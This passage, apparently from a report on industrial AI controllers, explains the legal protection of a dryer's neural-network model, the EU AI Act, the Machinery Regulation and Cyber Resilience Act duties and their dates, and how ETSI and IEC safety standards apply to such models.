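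The EU limits these bans for computer programs. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a licensed user may observe, study and test a program while running it as the licence allows, and a contract can't remove that right. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a company that had studied a licensed program and written its own with the same functions. The court also held that copyright doesn't protect a program's functions. It is also unsettled whether the right to study a program covers training a copy of a model on recorded setpoints. The dryer's owner could argue that this is the same kind of study, while the supplier could reply that the model's 449 fitted numbers are data rather than a program, so its ban is valid.

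Copying the outputs alone probably infringes nothing. Setpoints are numbers, and under *Feist v. Rural* (1991), US copyright protects a collection of facts only if their selection or arrangement is original. A log that records every setpoint in order does not meet that test. The EU has a separate right for databases that required substantial investment, but in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that investment in creating the data does not count. A supplier's spending on a network that generates setpoints probably would not count either. The outputs of language models are harder to classify because they can contain passages from copyrighted training documents.

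Copying the model's file may infringe copyright in the code, but it is doubtful that copyright protects the parameters, because a training program set them rather than a person. A patent could cover the control method regardless of how the copier learned it. The contract is therefore the supplier's best protection against a plant operator that trains a copy on its own log. But the contract binds only those who signed it, which may not include a competitor who later obtains the copy.

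### EU duties and dates

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act (2024) apply to high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties and changed the definition of a safety component. This definition often determines whether industrial AI is high-risk. An AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

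The dryer network optimises performance, so its status depends on what happens when it fails. Fine powder can explode, which makes overheating dangerous, but a separate safety system would shut the burner down first. The definition does not specify whether to assess the danger with or without that system. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. By that reasoning, the dryer network is not high-risk either.

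The examples leave the boundary unclear, though. An AI system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check. Many systems do both. The page also relies on draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

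Under the draft, an AI safety component at a water, gas, heating or electricity company is high-risk only if the company is also an officially designated critical entity, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same model could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. A designated company need not reveal its status to the supplier and can instead require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

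For these companies, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus extends the exemption to later units of the same model, so a private water company could install another unit of unchanged design in 2029 under the old rules. This gives suppliers a reason to keep old designs unchanged, including insecure ones. It is unclear whether retraining a network counts as a significant change, so plant operators should ask their suppliers to state the legal effect of each update.

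Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, these systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must address poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Confidentiality attacks presumably include extraction and inversion. The measures must suit the risk, which is sensible, but the article doesn't specify how many queries a model must withstand.

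<br>

The Omnibus moved the 2023 Machinery Regulation to a list of laws that must incorporate the AI requirements themselves, so Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply directly to an AI safety component in a machine. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, manufacturers should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers have to assess the risks using current technical standards and the state of science, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised before the final vote.

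The rest of the Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine's manufacturer must meet this requirement, but a plant can legally become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a machine. Adding an AI controller to an old dryer could count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard that requires extra protection.

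The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about them. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. OT equipment often lasts much longer, so a plant may need its contract to specify a longer one. Manufacturers must also compile a software bill of materials but don't have to give it to customers. A neural network in a device or on the plant's server would normally be covered, but a cloud service sold separately from any product generally would not.

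A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The table summarises the main duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: support staff's understanding of AI | Supplier and plant | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities | Supplier of the product | 11 September 2026 |
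| Machinery Regulation: general safety rules | Machine manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | Mainly the supplier; the operator must follow instructions and oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and support | Supplier of the product | 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation: AI safety components | Machine manufacturer | By 2 August 2028 |

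In December 2026, only the first two apply. A plant can also take on a supplier's duties by turning an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using the dryer network as its overheating protection. The original supplier must then provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not use its system this way, which suppliers have good reason to do in their contracts.

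If a company builds another supplier's model into a high-risk system, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule.

### Voluntary guidance in the US

The joint guidance from CISA, the NSA and other partners creates no comparable duties. In its announcement of the guidance, the NSA (2025) encourages owners to add AI only when the benefits outweigh the risks. A plant that ignores this faces no penalty under the guidance, although some industries have binding rules. For example, companies that run the main North American power grid must follow cybersecurity standards.

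The guidance is nevertheless more specific than the AI Act about what a plant should get from its supplier. An American plant can require its supplier to provide these things by writing them into the contract. A European plant should do the same, because most of its supplier's legal duties haven't taken effect yet and the dryer network may never count as high-risk.

### What the standards require

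ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the first edition of its AI security baseline, TS 104 223, in April 2025. According to ETSI (2025), it contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones that organisations can track. The December 2025 edition, EN 304 223, is a full European standard, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

ETSI divides most of the duties between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who deploy it. Both must design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and must prepare and test a recovery plan. Operators must log what the system does. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

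The standard covers AI systems in general, and some of its provisions fit a plant poorly. It suggests limiting how fast outsiders can query a model, which is hard to do with a controller. Operators must deliver security updates to users, but a plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install them. An organisation that decommissions a system must delete the relevant data and configuration details, although the plant may want them for a backup or an accident investigation. The standard sets no limit on how long a process may safely run without an output from the model.

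Its rules on notice of changes are incomplete too. System operators must tell users before updating a model. If the network runs on the plant's server, the plant is the system operator and the users are its own staff. The supplier must notify the plant of security updates but is only advised to help it evaluate other model changes.

Functional safety standards cover physical hazards thoroughly but were written mainly for conventional systems. IEC 61508, the general standard, requires evidence that a safety function works when needed. Engineers can trace each line of a conventional program to a requirement, but they can't do this with a model made up of 449 fitted numbers. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels.

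ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by its role in safety, from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI separated so well that it can't affect that function. The dryer network belongs at the separated end of this range if it can't change the burner's shutdown limit. TR 5469 gives guidance but no requirements, and the two bodies began work on a specification, TS 22440, to set them.

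Testing alone is a slow way to show that a neural network meets a safety standard. At the second-lowest safety level in IEC 61508, a rarely used safety function must fail on fewer than one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent, realistic tests without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The tests would have to include the rare faults that the function exists to handle, and engineers might have to repeat them all after the supplier retrained the network.
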